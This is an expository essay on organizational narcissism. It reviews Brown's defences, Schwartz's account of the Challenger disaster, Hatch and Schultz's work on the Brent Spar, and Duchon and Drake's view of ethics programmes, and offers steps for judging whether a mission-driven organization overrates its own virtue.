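# Organizational narcissism: how to judge whether a mission-driven organization overrates its own virtue

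## What it means to call an organization narcissistic

Organizational narcissism is an inflated self-image that has become part of an organization's stories, routines and decisions, and that its members defend against evidence. The idea is most useful, and hardest to apply, when the self-image is a moral one. The leaders of some AI companies, for example, say that their company is more responsible than its rivals. They may be right, or they may be flattering themselves. Their sincerity doesn't settle the matter, since vain people are usually sincere. To judge such a claim, an outsider or a worried employee needs some idea of what vanity in an organization would consist of. Management scholars borrowed theirs from the study of vanity in individuals.

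### Narcissism in a person

The word "narcissism" comes from the Greek myth of Narcissus, who fell in love with his own reflection, and a 1914 essay by Sigmund Freud did much to popularize it. *Narcissism in organizational contexts* (Campbell, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) defines narcissism as a relatively stable difference between people that consists of grandiosity, self-love and inflated self-views. Grandiose people feel special, superior and entitled to special treatment. They also crave admiration and have little empathy. To maintain their self-image, narcissists brag, seek attention and take credit for other people's work. When this succeeds, they feel good and grow more confident, which makes them want more. When it fails, they can turn aggressive. These efforts to maintain a self-image are the part of the concept that applies best to organizations, because they leave evidence that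 other people can see.

Narcissism in this sense is a trait, like extraversion. Everyone has some of it, and Campbell and colleagues report no cut-off score above which narcissists form a separate kind of person. Narcissistic personality disorder is a clinical diagnosis. *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* explains that a patient must meet at least five of the nine criteria in the American Psychiatric Association's manual, which include fantasies of unlimited success, exploitativeness and arrogance. According to Campbell and colleagues, the pattern must also cause distress or impairment, so an arrogant, exploitative man who feels fine, gets along tolerably with others and does his job reasonably well does not have the disorder.

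Nobody can put a company through that procedure. Calling an organization narcissistic is an analogy with the trait, and the main inconvenience is the same for both, since each is a matter of degree.

Many people also believe that a narcissist's swagger hides low self-esteem, an idea psychologists call the mask model. *Cortisol reactivity to psychosocial stress in vulnerable and grandiose narcissists* describes the role of self-esteem in narcissism as contentious, partly because the word covers two rather different types of people. Grandiose narcissists are bold, outgoing and dominant. Vulnerable narcissists are self-conscious and hypersensitive to rejection, though they share the sense of entitlement. According to *How Do People Conceptualize Narcissism and Narcissistic Individuals?*, self-esteem tends to be higher in people who score high on the grandiose form and lower in those who score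 high on the vulnerable one, so a boastful narcissist may not be hiding low self-esteem.

The dispute bears on organizations because Brown (1997), in *Narcissism, identity, and legitimacy*, applied the psychoanalytic notion of an ego defence to groups. An ego defence, such as denial or rationalization, protects self-esteem from threatening facts. Campbell and colleagues warn that the data behind the psychoanalytic work on narcissism are thin. Someone judging an organization does not need to settle the dispute, because they can find out whether managers bury bad news without knowing whether those managers are secretly insecure.

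### The self that an organization can be wrong about

Calling an organization narcissistic implies that it has something like a self to overrate. That self is usually taken to be organizational identity, meaning what members see as central, lasting and distinctive about their organization. Duchon and Drake (2009), in *Organizational Narcissism and Virtuous Behavior*, take this definition from the management scholar Whetten and describe identity as both a claim about who we are and a way of doing things, which shows in programmes, policies and procedures. Grant and McGhee, in *Organisational Narcissism*, note that Whetten treats identity as something nobody can observe directly, so observers infer it from its effects. This limits any judgement that an organization is narcissistic, because all the evidence about its self-image is indirect, such as what executives put in speeches, which reports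 they act on and what sort of person they promote.

A mission-driven organization is a firm or charity that gives a moral or social purpose as its main reason to exist. Because its identity is a moral claim, its members can easily go from thinking it is distinctive to thinking it is better. For example, it's hard to explain what sets a responsible company apart without implying that other companies are less responsible.

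Organizational identification is a person's tie to an organization. *Where there is light, there is dark*, a review of the harms that strong identification can cause, describes it as a perception of oneness with the organization, in which people define themselves partly by what they see as its central attributes. It includes knowing that one belongs, valuing the membership and having feelings about it. None of this requires claiming that the organization is superior. A nurse can feel that her hospital is part of who she is and still think the hospital across town is just as good.

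Identification does give people a reason to think well of their employer, though. According to the theory summarized in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Collective OCB*, employees like to identify with organizations of high standing because doing so raises their own sense of worth. Psychologists call the desire to keep or improve a positive view of oneself self-enhancement. Collective self-enhancement, the group version, is best defined as rating one's own group higher than the facts support, whatever the motive. Members can do this out of vanity, or because they know their colleagues' good deeds in detail and know little about their rivals'.

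### Four things that go by one name

People who call a company narcissistic may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

People who call an organization narcissistic may mean its leader. A chief executive who wants his face on every magazine cover is a narcissistic leader, though his organization may be modest. The harm such leaders do is fairly well documented. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), which reports two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier ones), found a correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, with a plausible range of 0.30 to 0.58, based on 24 samples and 5,498 people. The correlation with followers' narcissism was much smaller, at 0.13. But having a narcissistic leader doesn't distinguish one organization from another very well, because most leaders have a narcissistic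 dimension, as Kets de Vries and Miller suggested in early theoretical work reviewed in Braun's *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations* (2017).

Or they may mean someone who can't tell where he ends and the organization begins, such as a founder who spends the firm's money on himself because in his mind the firm is him. Galvin, Lange and Ashforth (2015) named this condition in *Narcissistic Organizational Identification*. Someone with it sees himself as core to the organization, whereas people who identify with an organization in the ordinary way see it as core to themselves. Galvin and colleagues wanted to explain why some powerful people who identify strongly with an organization also exploit it. In their theory, a sense of control over the organization, a feeling of owning it, and the beliefs that others think highly of it and see the person in terms of it normally produce healthy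 attachment. They argue that the same conditions lead someone who is already narcissistic to treat the organization as an extension of himself, and therefore as his to use.

The evidence for this is still slight. Schyns, Lagowska and Braun, in *Me, Me, Me*, gave 310 British employees a six-item measure that Galvin and colleagues had proposed, along with questionnaires on narcissism and, a few days later, on the wish to lead. They expected narcissistic identification to strengthen grandiose narcissists' wish to lead, but found no detectable effect. For vulnerable narcissists they found one effect in the predicted direction, which passed only a lenient statistical test. They suggest that the attitude may matter more among top executives, where Galvin and colleagues originally located it. The study did not measure exploitation, so the theory's central claim remains open.

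Third, calling an organization narcissistic can mean that many of its members share a belief. Collective narcissism is a member's belief that the group is exceptional and that others fail to recognize it. Engineers across a firm would show it if they agreed that only their company is fit to be trusted with its technology, and that the press and regulators refuse to see this. The grievance about recognition distinguishes collective narcissism from simply identifying with the group. Psychologists call the belief agentic when it concerns the group's power, competence and status, and communal when it concerns the group's morality and helpfulness. A claim to be more responsible than one's rivals is communal.

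Collective narcissism has only a weak to moderate correlation with individual narcissism, according to *A Small Price to Pay*, a paper on national narcissism, so modest people could hold a very grand opinion of their company. *Can ingroup love harm the ingroup?* (Cichocka, Cislak and colleagues, 2022) reports a series of studies in which people high in collective narcissism were more willing to treat members of their own group as instruments. In one of these studies, an experiment on workplace teams with 579 participants, the effect was stronger towards the group's own members than towards outsiders. Ordinary identification with the group, by contrast, was associated with less of this treatment or made no significant difference.

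Leaders can also be narcissistic about their organization, which is distinct from being narcissistic about themselves. *Rola narcyzmu liderów oraz form identyfikacji organizacyjnej kadry w kształtowaniu jakości relacji* (Bąba, 2024), a Polish doctoral thesis, examined both in 29 businesses with 941 participants. Working relations were worse where the top leader was narcissistic about the organization, and better where the leader had a secure attachment to it, meaning a positive attachment without defensiveness. They were also better where the leader's narcissism about himself took the communal form. However, the sample included only 29 top leaders, and the pattern did not hold consistently among the leaders of 24 teams in a single organization.

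In the remaining case, the belief is built into the organization's procedures. Duchon and Burns (2008) recount in *Organizational Narcissism* that accountants at the energy company Enron valued contracts at the profits Enron itself projected and ignored market prices. Even a modest, careful newcomer who followed that procedure would have produced flattering numbers. This is organizational narcissism in the strict sense, and a rough test for it is whether the behavior continues when the people change. If the boasting stops when a new chief executive arrives, the fault was probably the old one's, but if the new one starts to boast within a year, the fault was probably in the organization.

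Influence can run in both directions between these levels. Grant and McGhee argue, from the collapse of two New Zealand finance companies, that narcissistic directors and executives produce narcissistic organizations, and that the board is ultimately responsible because it picks the people at the top. *Human Me Sources or Human We Sources* (2025) argues the reverse, that cut-throat selection of leaders, special programmes for "high potentials" and very high executive pay encourage leaders to see themselves as a special kind of person. Both arguments rest on theory and cases, without measurements of how strong the influence is. They suggest that an observer who finds narcissism at one level should check the others, without assuming that it will be there.

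### Three possible findings

Starting with the question "is this organization narcissistic?" is a mistake because the investigation then tends to collect whatever looks like vanity, but a flattering self-description may be true. For example, a charity's director might say that the charity is the most honest fundraiser in its field, and an independent auditor who ranks ten such charities on honesty might put it first.

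If the auditor ranks the organization first or close to it, the director was correct. Saying so in public may be tactless, but it isn't delusional.

If the auditor ranks the charity fifth, whether it is narcissistic depends on how people respond. The director might be embarrassed, drop the line from the brochure and ask what the top four do differently, while the staff remain glad to work there. In that case, the charity is *proud* within reason. It overrated itself, as groups do, but corrected the error when someone pointed it out.

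The director might instead question the auditor's competence, hire a friendlier auditor, and stop inviting a colleague to meetings because they keep bringing up the ranking. In that case the self-image is both inflated and defended, and *narcissistic* is a fair word for it.

Some writers also use "narcissism" for the middle case. Grant and McGhee, following Brown, describe a continuum from healthy to pathological. Duchon and Burns call the clothing company Liz Claiborne a healthy narcissist, meaning that its people were confident without self-aggrandizement, tried to earn success instead of feeling entitled to it, and used data to learn. Duchon and Burns already knew what had happened to the companies they discussed, so their cases illustrate the categories but do not test them. "Proud" is a better word for the middle case, because nearly every functioning organization has some healthy self-regard,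 and a word that fits nearly all of them doesn't help in judging any one.

Staff pride is weak evidence in either direction. *Ethical climate as moderator in the indirect relationship between dark triad traits*, a study of Polish employees, found that more narcissistic employees took more pride in their organization, and concluded that such people don't need assurance that their workplace is ethical to feel proud of it.

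An organization can be right about its own virtue and still ignore criticism. Its claim is true for now, but nobody inside will notice when it stops being true. An organization that is right about itself will also sometimes dispute a bad audit, and from outside this looks just like denial. Telling a justified rebuttal from a defensive one takes detailed knowledge of the facts in dispute, and when nobody has a decent outside measure, the honest course may be to reach no finding.

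The judgement then goes roughly as follows:

1. Write the claim down in a form that could turn out false, and note who makes it: one leader, many members, or official documents and procedures.
2. Look at how people there handle unwelcome facts. Denial and rationalization count, and so does self-serving attribution, which means crediting successes to oneself and blaming failures on circumstances or other people.
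3. Find an outside measure of the same quality and work out the criterion discrepancy, the gap between how the group ranks itself and how the outside measure ranks it. For the charity that came fifth, it is four places.
4. Ask the members, by questionnaire if they will allow it, whether they merely like the place or also think that the world fails to appreciate it.
5. Allow for the mission. A moral purpose can supply good reasons for an unusual decision, and it can also supply excuses.
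6. Weigh all this against what an ordinary proud organization would show, then choose among the three findings and state how confident the choice is.
7. Say what evidence would change the finding, which is also a fair thing to ask of the organization's own leaders.

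## How organizations protect their self-image: Brown's account

Brown tried to explain why people in an organization can mishandle unwelcome facts without anyone deciding to lie. He argued that members draw part of their self-esteem from the organization, so they defend it much as they defend themselves. He listed five defences that an observer can look for, though a weakness of his theory is that a company has no psyche.

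### From members' self-esteem to the organization's conduct

Brown started from Freud. In Grant and McGhee's summary, Freud believed that infants experience themselves as the centre of a loving world, and that adults imagine they could return to that state by becoming a certain kind of person, the "ego ideal". Nobody ever becomes that person, and people protect themselves from this disappointment with ego defences. Brown's argument about organizations depends only on the idea that people need to think well of themselves and make an effort to keep doing so.

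He then relied on the social psychologists Henri Tajfel and John Turner, whose theory holds that people's sense of who they are comes partly from the groups they belong to. A nurse who has spent twenty years at one hospital gets some of her self-esteem from its good name. If a newspaper reports that the hospital's surgeons hid a string of deaths, she feels accused, though she has never worked in surgery, and she wants the report to be wrong. Many of her colleagues want the same, including some who answer the newspaper's questions, draft the annual report or decide whether to open an inquiry. If they let that wish guide their work, the hospital issues a denial and holds no inquiry. In Brown's terms, they have defended the organization's self-esteem through what they did in its name.

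The defences also support the organization's legitimacy, meaning people's belief that it deserves to exist and to operate as it does. Brown was interested in the legitimacy that members themselves grant. A doctor who accepts that the deaths were unavoidable can keep believing the hospital deserves her loyalty, and if the health ministry accepts that explanation too, the hospital keeps its funding. Because the same statement can comfort staff and persuade outsiders, it is hard to tell from the statement alone whether its writers believe it.

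Any link in this chain can fail. An agency nurse on a two-week contract may not care about the hospital's name, a report of overspending on the car park may hurt nobody's pride, and the person who answers the newspaper may be a lawyer worried about damages. Brown said he aimed to enlarge and illustrate the argument, and illustrations can't show how often the whole chain holds. Still, if the argument is right, people should defend the organization hardest when they identify with it strongly and the bad news concerns the quality they are proudest of, which in a mission-driven organization is its virtue.

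### The five defences

Imagine a ferry company whose staff consider it the safest on its coast, and suppose that one of its ferries has hit a pier.

The company's spokesman says that nobody had any warning of a steering fault, but the maintenance log has three entries about it. This is denial, which Brown defined as disclaiming awareness of, knowledge of or responsibility for a fault. According to Grant and McGhee, he found it in statements by spokespeople, propaganda campaigns, annual reports and myths. A myth might be the story, told to every new deckhand, that the company has never lost a passenger, which is true only if one starts counting in 1962. An observer can record denial by comparing the dates when people in the organization learned of a fault with the dates when they said they knew nothing about it.

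Once the log is public, the spokesman may admit that the ferry sailed with a known fault and explain that the islanders needed their medicine. Rationalization is a justification that presents unacceptable conduct in a socially acceptable form. Grant and McGhee cite a study by Ketola (2006) of an oil company that moved from denial to rationalization. Its people first denied accusations of misconduct, but when confronted with an oil spill, they accepted responsibility and played down the harm. A justification may also be good, as this one would be if the islanders really were short of medicine, so the observer should note when it first appeared. It was probably a reason if the captain wrote it down before sailing, but it may be an excuse if it first appeared in a press release a week later.

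Denial and rationalization are easy to define separately but may be hard to separate in practice. *Organizational Narcissism: Scale Development and Performance Outcomes* (2015), a later attempt to build a questionnaire, combined them into a single dimension after a factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. An observer who can't decide which of the two a press release contains can record it as either without losing much information.

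Attributional egotism is Brown's term for self-serving attribution. In its annual report, the ferry company credits a punctual summer to excellent seamanship and blames a late winter on fog. Grant and McGhee mention that it also appears in publicity campaigns and media manipulation. It is the easiest defence to count, because an observer can mark every sentence that explains a result, then tally how many good and bad results the writers attribute to the company and how many to circumstances. The tally needs a comparison, since other companies also write self-serving reports and fog does delay ferries. If a rival crossed the same water in the same fog and arrived on time, fog is a poor explanation.

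A sense of entitlement is harder to document because it is a belief about what one deserves. Brown connected entitlement in individuals with a strong belief in their right to exploit others and an inability to empathize with them. In an organization, it is the assumption that success will and should continue, and that the organization may therefore use people, resources and other organizations to secure it. The ferry company's directors might object to an open tender for their route, arguing that the company has always run it. Requests for exemptions are good evidence of entitlement, particularly when the same directors want the rule enforced against everyone else. So is the treatment of suppliers and junior staff who can't easily complain.

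Brown also noticed that narcissists may despise the people whose approval they need. An organization's staff can do the same, for example by dismissing journalists as ignorant while displaying every press award in the lobby.

The remaining defence, ego aggrandizement, means overestimating one's abilities or achievements. Brown associated it with self-absorption, exhibitionism, claims to uniqueness and a sense of invulnerability. Duchon and Drake, who build their own theory on his, list some of the forms it takes in organizations: flattering commissioned histories, speeches in which executives claim uniqueness, and buildings and office layouts that display status. The observer can collect every claim that contains a word like "only", "first" or "unlike" and check each one. The observer can also look up the organization's worst year and see how many pages a commissioned history gives it. A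 grand headquarters is weaker evidence, since a company may build one to impress customers or to suit its chairman's taste.

Brown's list of narcissistic traits also includes anxiety, which he didn't count as a defence because it is the condition that the defences relieve. In an organization, anxiety corresponds to social instability and alienation. These are hard to observe from outside, and alienation can have other causes, such as bad pay. An outside observer is therefore likely to have good evidence of apparent defences but poor evidence of what they defend against.

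Internal documents help distinguish deception from self-deception. If the ferry company's board minutes record a frank discussion of the steering fault while its spokesman denies the fault, the board is deceiving the public, and Brown's theory is not needed to explain why. If the minutes contain the same comforting story as the press release, the directors may have persuaded themselves it is true. Directors can be guarded in minutes too, especially when they expect a court to read them.

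### Schwartz and the Challenger disaster

Before Brown, Schwartz (1987) had built a theory of organizations on Freud's idea of narcissism in *On the Psychodynamics of Organizational Totalitarianism*. Its central concept is the "organization ideal", an image of the organization as perfectly adapted to its surroundings, with members who fit together perfectly. Committed members take this imaginary organization as the model of what they should become. Brown describes members who protect their self-esteem as ordinary people do every day, rather than members in love with a fantasy, as Schwartz does.

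In a 1989 article, Schwartz applied the theory to NASA and the 1986 Challenger disaster, in which the space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven crew members. He argued that NASA suffered from "organizational decay", a general ineffectiveness that develops when people stop coping with reality and start acting out the organization's ideal character. Hudson's *Failing to meet the Challenge(r)* (2016) quotes the article at length.

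The decay begins with a bad decision, which in NASA's case was to build the shuttle on the cheap. Every organization makes bad decisions, but managers who believe theirs is perfect justify the decision and become committed to it. They then promote people who help to keep up appearances, and who know the ideal well but understand less and less of what is actually happening. Competent realists conclude that the organization's real purpose is to admire itself. Some of them withdraw, some play along and some leave, and Schwartz thought those who leave are arguably the most productive. He doubted that executives could cure the condition with a programme, because the cure is for people to accept their own limits.

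Brown's list of defences doesn't explain why the fault would last. One reason is that defensive managers can hire and promote people like themselves until, after some years, nobody in a senior post remembers the facts that the defences were hiding. An observer can check for this by comparing the careers of people who reported problems with those of similar colleagues who didn't. Schwartz made a related claim in *Narcissism Project and Corporate Decay* (1991), using General Motors to illustrate how people learn that they get ahead by dramatizing a fantasy of the organization's perfection.

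Some evidence supports his reading of NASA. The disaster happened because an O-ring, a seal in one of the booster rockets, failed. *NASA's Rejection of Reality Caused the Challenger Calamity and Suggests Organizational Psychosis*, a later paper close to Schwartz's view, points out that engineers feared such a failure and managers discounted it. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, the writer Adam Higginbotham found that earlier successes had led many people at NASA to think of the agency as "almost infallible". But people can become overconfident after a run of successes without defending themselves against anything.

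The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which she called the normalization of deviance: departures from a safety standard gradually become normal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers knew the seals were a problem and used heat-resistant putty to deal with it. Because the shuttle kept coming back, people at NASA came to treat the problem as an acceptable risk. When engineers warned about the cold weather before Challenger's last flight, they didn't have enough data to persuade the managers. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have had an inflated opinion of NASA. The philosopher Allinson, in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, objected that Vaughan made the launch look routine and inevitable. His objection concerns moral responsibility, so even if he is right, Vaughan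 could still be right about how the seals came to seem safe.

The passages Hudson quotes do little to decide between Schwartz and Vaughan. To show that NASA rewarded ideology over competence, Schwartz drew on Joseph Trento's *Prescription for Disaster* (1987), which describes how James Beggs, the head of the agency, fared with the Reagan White House. Trento wrote that outward loyalty to conservative doctrine mattered more there than the quality of the work. If he was right, this is evidence of promotion by ideology, but the ideology was a political party's view of business and government and had little to do with NASA's opinion of itself. Anyone judging another organization therefore needs evidence that people not only ignored a string of warnings but resisted them because of what they implied about the organization.

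### When an organization stops responding to outsiders

Hatch and Schultz (2002), in *The dynamics of organizational identity*, cite Brown's diagnosis but explain narcissism differently. They start from the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, who divided the self into a "me", the attitudes of others that a person has taken on, and an "I", which responds to those attitudes. They argue that an organization's counterpart to the "I" is its culture, the largely unspoken assumptions its members share, and that the "me" forms when members take on the image outsiders have of them.

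Four processes connect culture, identity and image. Members see the organization through outsiders' eyes (mirroring) and interpret what they see using their own assumptions (reflecting). They put those assumptions into claims about who they are (expressing), and the claims influence what outsiders think (impressing). Hatch and Schultz take an example of mirroring from an earlier study of the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which runs bus and train stations. Homeless people had gathered in the stations, and the community and the press blamed the Port Authority. Its staff disliked how the newspapers portrayed them, and the organization acted on behalf of homeless people.

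Hatch and Schultz argue that organizations become narcissistic when mirroring stops. Members express their view of themselves, reflect on that expression and mistake the result for outside opinion. The main example is the oil company Royal Dutch Shell, which planned to sink the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, in the ocean. When Greenpeace objected, Shell's managers at first denied any guilt and refused to talk. They relied on technical risk analysis, supported by scientific data from the British government, while television stations around the world showed activists tying themselves to the structure. Afterwards, the company set up a website to collect criticism. Hatch and Schultz conclude that organizational narcissism is rarely permanent, because the neglected outsiders either correct it or help to destroy the organization.

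The diagnosis depends on whether Shell's managers listened, so it would stand even if their risk analysis was right and dumping was the safest option. Organizational narcissism as defined here is slightly different, because it requires an inflated self-image. Public opinion is also a poor substitute for an outside measure of the quality being judged, since journalists and campaigners can misjudge a company just as its staff can. Shell's case is therefore better evidence that the organization was closed than that it was vain. To find out whether an organization is closed, an observer can list the five most serious outside criticisms of the last few years and ask who in the organization met the critics and what, if anything, changed.

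### The objection that organizations have no ego

A sceptic will say that Brown and Schwartz confuse a company with a person. In psychoanalysis, denial happens in a mind that can't bear something. A company has no mind and feels no anxiety, so its "denial" is either a figure of speech or a loose name for what several employees did.

Brown's reply accepts most of this. In a passage that Duchon and Drake quote, he equated an organization's self-esteem with the "collective self-esteem" of the people who act on its behalf. Hatch and Schultz quote a similar passage, which identifies an organization's needs with those of members whose image of it influences how they act. On this view, an organization has no ego separate from its members. Individuals such as the nurse, the press officer and the director feel the anxiety, and it counts as the organization's because they act in its name.

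Basing the theory on what members feel answers the charge of mysticism, but someone who has only an annual report doesn't know what members feel. It is also unclear whose feelings count. Hatch and Schultz point out that powerful managers can refuse to listen to market researchers and other people with less influence, so "collective" self-esteem may in practice mean the self-esteem of a few directors. The theory also fits badly with narcissism that is built into procedures. The modest newcomer at Enron who followed the accounting rules produced flattering numbers, but his self-esteem didn't depend on those numbers.

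David Whetten's work on organizations as actors offers a better way to deal with procedures. According to Grant and McGhee, he holds that modern society treats organizations in many respects like individuals, giving them power to act and holding them responsible for what they do. Whetten developed this view with Brayden King and Teppo Felin in *Finding the Organization in Organizational Theory* (2010), which assumes that outsiders attribute actions to organizations and that organizations have intentions. This matches legal practice, since a court can fine a ferry company for a false safety certificate without working out which employee meant to deceive.

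Some philosophers go further. *Interpreting Organizations* (2002), a doctoral dissertation, argues that certain groups really are agents with intentions, so saying that a group believes or wants something can be literally true. *Organizations as Actors* more practically traces how a large organization arrives at "knowledge" and "action" through what its individual members do. It also predicts considerable disunity, for instance from conflicts of interest. On an account like this, a company could be said to know about a fault once the report has reached someone with the authority to act on it, and an observer can check whether that has happened.

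Whetten's view doesn't imply that companies have feelings. Someone can believe that Shell decided to dump the Brent Spar without believing that Shell was afraid of anything. The view therefore supports the claim that a company denied a fault, but leaves open whether it did so to protect its self-esteem.

If the talk of ego is only an analogy, most of the practical method still works. An observer can still record that people acting for an organization denied documented faults or claimed credit they hadn't earned, and can compare what they say about themselves with an outside measure. But the observer can no longer infer one defence from another. A person's defences protect a single ego, so several would naturally occur together. In a company, the chairman may have ordered the marble while the legal department wrote the denial, so each defence needs its own evidence.

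Ordinary motives such as bonuses, the share price and the fear of lawsuits can also produce every item on Brown's list. Comparing how an organization handles a large loss that isn't embarrassing with how it handles an embarrassing failure that costs little helps to separate pride from money. If the ferry company promptly admits a large loss on fuel contracts but spends months fighting a small fine for a safety lapse, pride is the better explanation, unless the fine would also raise its insurance premiums. If it admits the lapse and hides the loss, the motive was probably money.

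### Where Brown puts the limit

Brown did not regard mild defences as a disease, and some defensiveness is useful, since a hospital whose staff took every hostile article to heart would be hard to run. Hatch and Schultz call the opposite fault hyper-adaptation, in which managers give outside opinion so much weight that they lose sight of what the organization is. One of their examples is the Coca-Cola Company, which introduced New Coke after very careful market research indicated that the brand needed renewing. Customers protested because the old drink was part of their lives.

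In Brown's account, self-esteem becomes excessive when it involves "grandiose and impossible fantasies serving as substitutes for reality". In later work with Ken Starkey, he argued that heavy defences harm learning by making people less able and less willing to look for information that would change their routines. Neither statement provides a way to measure the problem, and a fantasy is easier to recognize after a collapse than before it.

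The word "substitutes" suggests checking whether the comforting story has replaced the repair. The ferry company may blame the collision on fog in its annual report while its engineers fit new steering gear to the whole fleet. The report is self-serving, but the company has acted on the facts, roughly as one would expect of a *proud* organization. If the directors cancel the new steering gear because they believe the report, they have crossed Brown's limit. Work orders and budgets are therefore better evidence than press releases. A missing repair can also mean the company ran out of money, so the observer should find out whether anyone proposed the repair and what reason the directors gave for refusing it.

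## From self-image to misconduct: Duchon and Drake's account

Brown mainly studied how people protect an organization's good opinion of itself, while Duchon and Drake asked how this affects people's conduct. They argue that an organization with an extremely narcissistic identity can't behave ethically, even if nobody who works there means any harm. They accept that every organization has to make some effort to maintain its identity, so their claim applies only to extreme cases.

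### Identity as character

Duchon and Drake base their argument on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's modern version of virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that judges people more by their character than by whether they follow rules. An honest person doesn't normally consult a rule against lying before she answers a question, because lying hardly occurs to her. Duchon and Drake think an organization's identity works in much the same way: it determines what its people notice and what they never think to ask.

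Suppose the managers of a lender meet to approve a loan with a fee that most borrowers will overlook. The approval form has boxes for expected revenue, legal risk and competitors' prices. New managers learn the form in their first month, and after a year or two they think in its terms. The managers take advantage of their customers without deciding to, because nobody at the meeting asks whether the fee is fair, although several of them would be furious to pay it themselves.

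In this theory, whether someone asks about fairness depends on whether the lender has a moral identity. Duchon and Drake take the term from the management scholar Gary Weaver, who meant a self-concept organized around moral traits that define what one is and incline one to act on them. Without a moral identity, people don't judge their decisions by ethical standards, so misconduct can arise "unintentionally, even without awareness".

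So far the lender could be greedy or badly run without being vain. Duchon and Drake blur this point, because they sometimes blame misconduct on the missing moral traits and sometimes on the motive to protect the organization's identity, which they think is stronger than the motive to behave morally. Narcissism matters only in the second explanation. Suppose a trainee does ask whether the fee is fair. At an indifferent lender, her manager might drop the fee if it brings in little money. At a narcissistic one, her colleagues take the question as an accusation about their character, and they defend the fee to defend themselves. After they have done this a few times, the fee is part of how the lender works, and they can keep charging it with a clear conscience.

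The claim that such an organization cannot behave ethically is too strong, since a lender with no moral traits may still treat borrowers decently out of habit or fear of the regulator. The theory can also become circular. If the only evidence that a company lacks a moral identity is that its people did wrong, the missing identity doesn't explain why they did it. An observer needs separate evidence, preferably from before the scandal. For the lender, the observer could read the minutes of forty ordinary approval meetings and count how often anyone mentioned fairness.

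### Why they expect ethics programmes to fail

Many large companies have a formal ethics programme, which usually includes a written code, some training and a way to report problems. Duchon and Drake expect an extremely narcissistic organization to have one too, probably an elaborate one. Its leaders hire expensive consultants and make sure the press praises the result. The programme gives them something else to boast about but doesn't change how the business operates.

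When someone accuses the company of misconduct, its lawyers can also offer the programme itself as a defence, a use Duchon and Drake call "legal camouflage".

Duchon and Drake attach more importance to how the programme shifts blame onto individuals. When every employee has had ethics training, a lapse looks like one person's bad behaviour. If a newspaper exposes the lender's hidden fee, the directors can dismiss the product manager, who completed the fairness course, and keep the approval form that produced the fee. Duchon and Drake expect that the programme will eventually even "find" evidence that the organization behaves ethically. For example, the lender might announce that 98 per cent of its staff have passed the course.

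Duchon and Drake illustrate this prediction with a single company, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. Testing it would require comparing similar programmes in narcissistic and modest organizations, which they did not do. Modest firms also have reasons to boast about their programmes and to mention them in court. American sentencing guidelines, for example, allow a lower fine for a company that had an effective compliance programme. Programmes can also fail for reasons other than narcissism. Duchon and Drake cite Linda Treviño and Michael Brown, who argue that ethics programmes need a wider culture that supports ethical conduct every day, and a modest firm that pays its sales staff to mislead people will get little from a training course.

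How an organization handles blame is therefore the most informative of these signs. After a lapse, an observer can ask whether anyone reviewed the targets, forms and bonuses that made it likely, or whether the matter ended with a dismissal. The observer can also ask the ethics staff for an example of a profitable plan they stopped. If the staff can't name one from the past ten years, the ethics programme may exist mainly for appearances, though perhaps nobody proposed anything bad enough to stop.

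### Five attributes and three forms

For a description of the extreme case, Duchon and Drake turn to Mark Stein, a management scholar who in 2003 published a study of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Stein gave a narcissistic organization five attributes:

1. Its members believe it is extraordinarily special and unique, to a degree that goes beyond pride and amounts to delusion.
2. They unconsciously feel that it is all-powerful, and that anything of value rightly belongs to it, so they can't recognize value elsewhere.
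3. They believe it knows everything relevant, inside and outside its walls.
4. They dismiss other organizations, people and information with a kind of triumphant contempt.
5. These attitudes have become a permanent part of how it functions.

The last attribute separates an organization's character from a passing mood, such as the contempt a sales team can feel for its competitors in the week after it wins a big contract. The other four are beliefs and feelings, which an outsider has to infer from conduct, such as whether anyone at the company ever hires from a rival, buys a better product from outside or reads a competitor's research.

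Duchon and Burns had already tried to describe such conduct in 2008. They distinguished two extreme forms of organizational narcissism. In the high self-esteem form, people love the organization too much and can't see its weaknesses. In the low self-esteem form, they hate it too much and can't see its strengths. They placed a healthy form between the two, and compared all three on self-aggrandizement, entitlement and denial. The most useful of their comparisons are these:

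| What to look at | High self-esteem form | Low self-esteem form | Healthy form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-aggrandizement: headquarters | Showy, by a famous architect | Hidden away or heavily guarded | Reflects pride in the place |
| Self-aggrandizement: risk | Managers bet the company | Managers bet nothing | Managers consider risks carefully |
| Self-aggrandizement: favourite stories | Great triumphs | Great mistakes avoided | Problems solved |
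| Entitlement: belief about success | "We deserve it" | "We don't deserve it" | "We can earn it" |
| Entitlement: treatment of people | Aggressive exploitation | Passive-aggressive exploitation, with a show of being the victim | Respect, and credit for colleagues' work |
| Denial: unwelcome data | The data are wrong, so people ignore them | Nobody can trust the data, so people repackage them | The data are useful, so people look for more |
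| Denial: dissent | Managers shout it down in public | Managers call it uninformed | Managers ask for it |
| Denial: who wins praise | Flatterers | Prophets of doom | Talented people |

The low self-esteem form doesn't fit the strict sense of organizational narcissism, which requires an inflated self-image. It also makes the scheme hard to prove wrong. Because a grand headquarters is a sign of one disorder and a hidden headquarters is a sign of the other, an observer who has already decided that a company is sick can use almost any building as evidence, and can use boasting or its absence in the same way. The rows on denial are better because an outsider has some chance of checking them. In both extreme forms people reject unwelcome evidence, while in the healthy form they look for it.

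### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management was a hedge fund that began trading in 1994 and nearly collapsed in September 1998. Its partners included the finance theorists Robert Merton and Myron Scholes. Duchon and Drake, following Stein, blame the near-collapse on narcissism. In their account, the partners thought their method of calculating risk let them predict and control the future, and a sense of entitlement led them to take enormous risks in places they didn't know, such as Russia. They cite the fund's leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own capital, which reached 50 to 1 in 1998, when the industry norm was 2 to 1.

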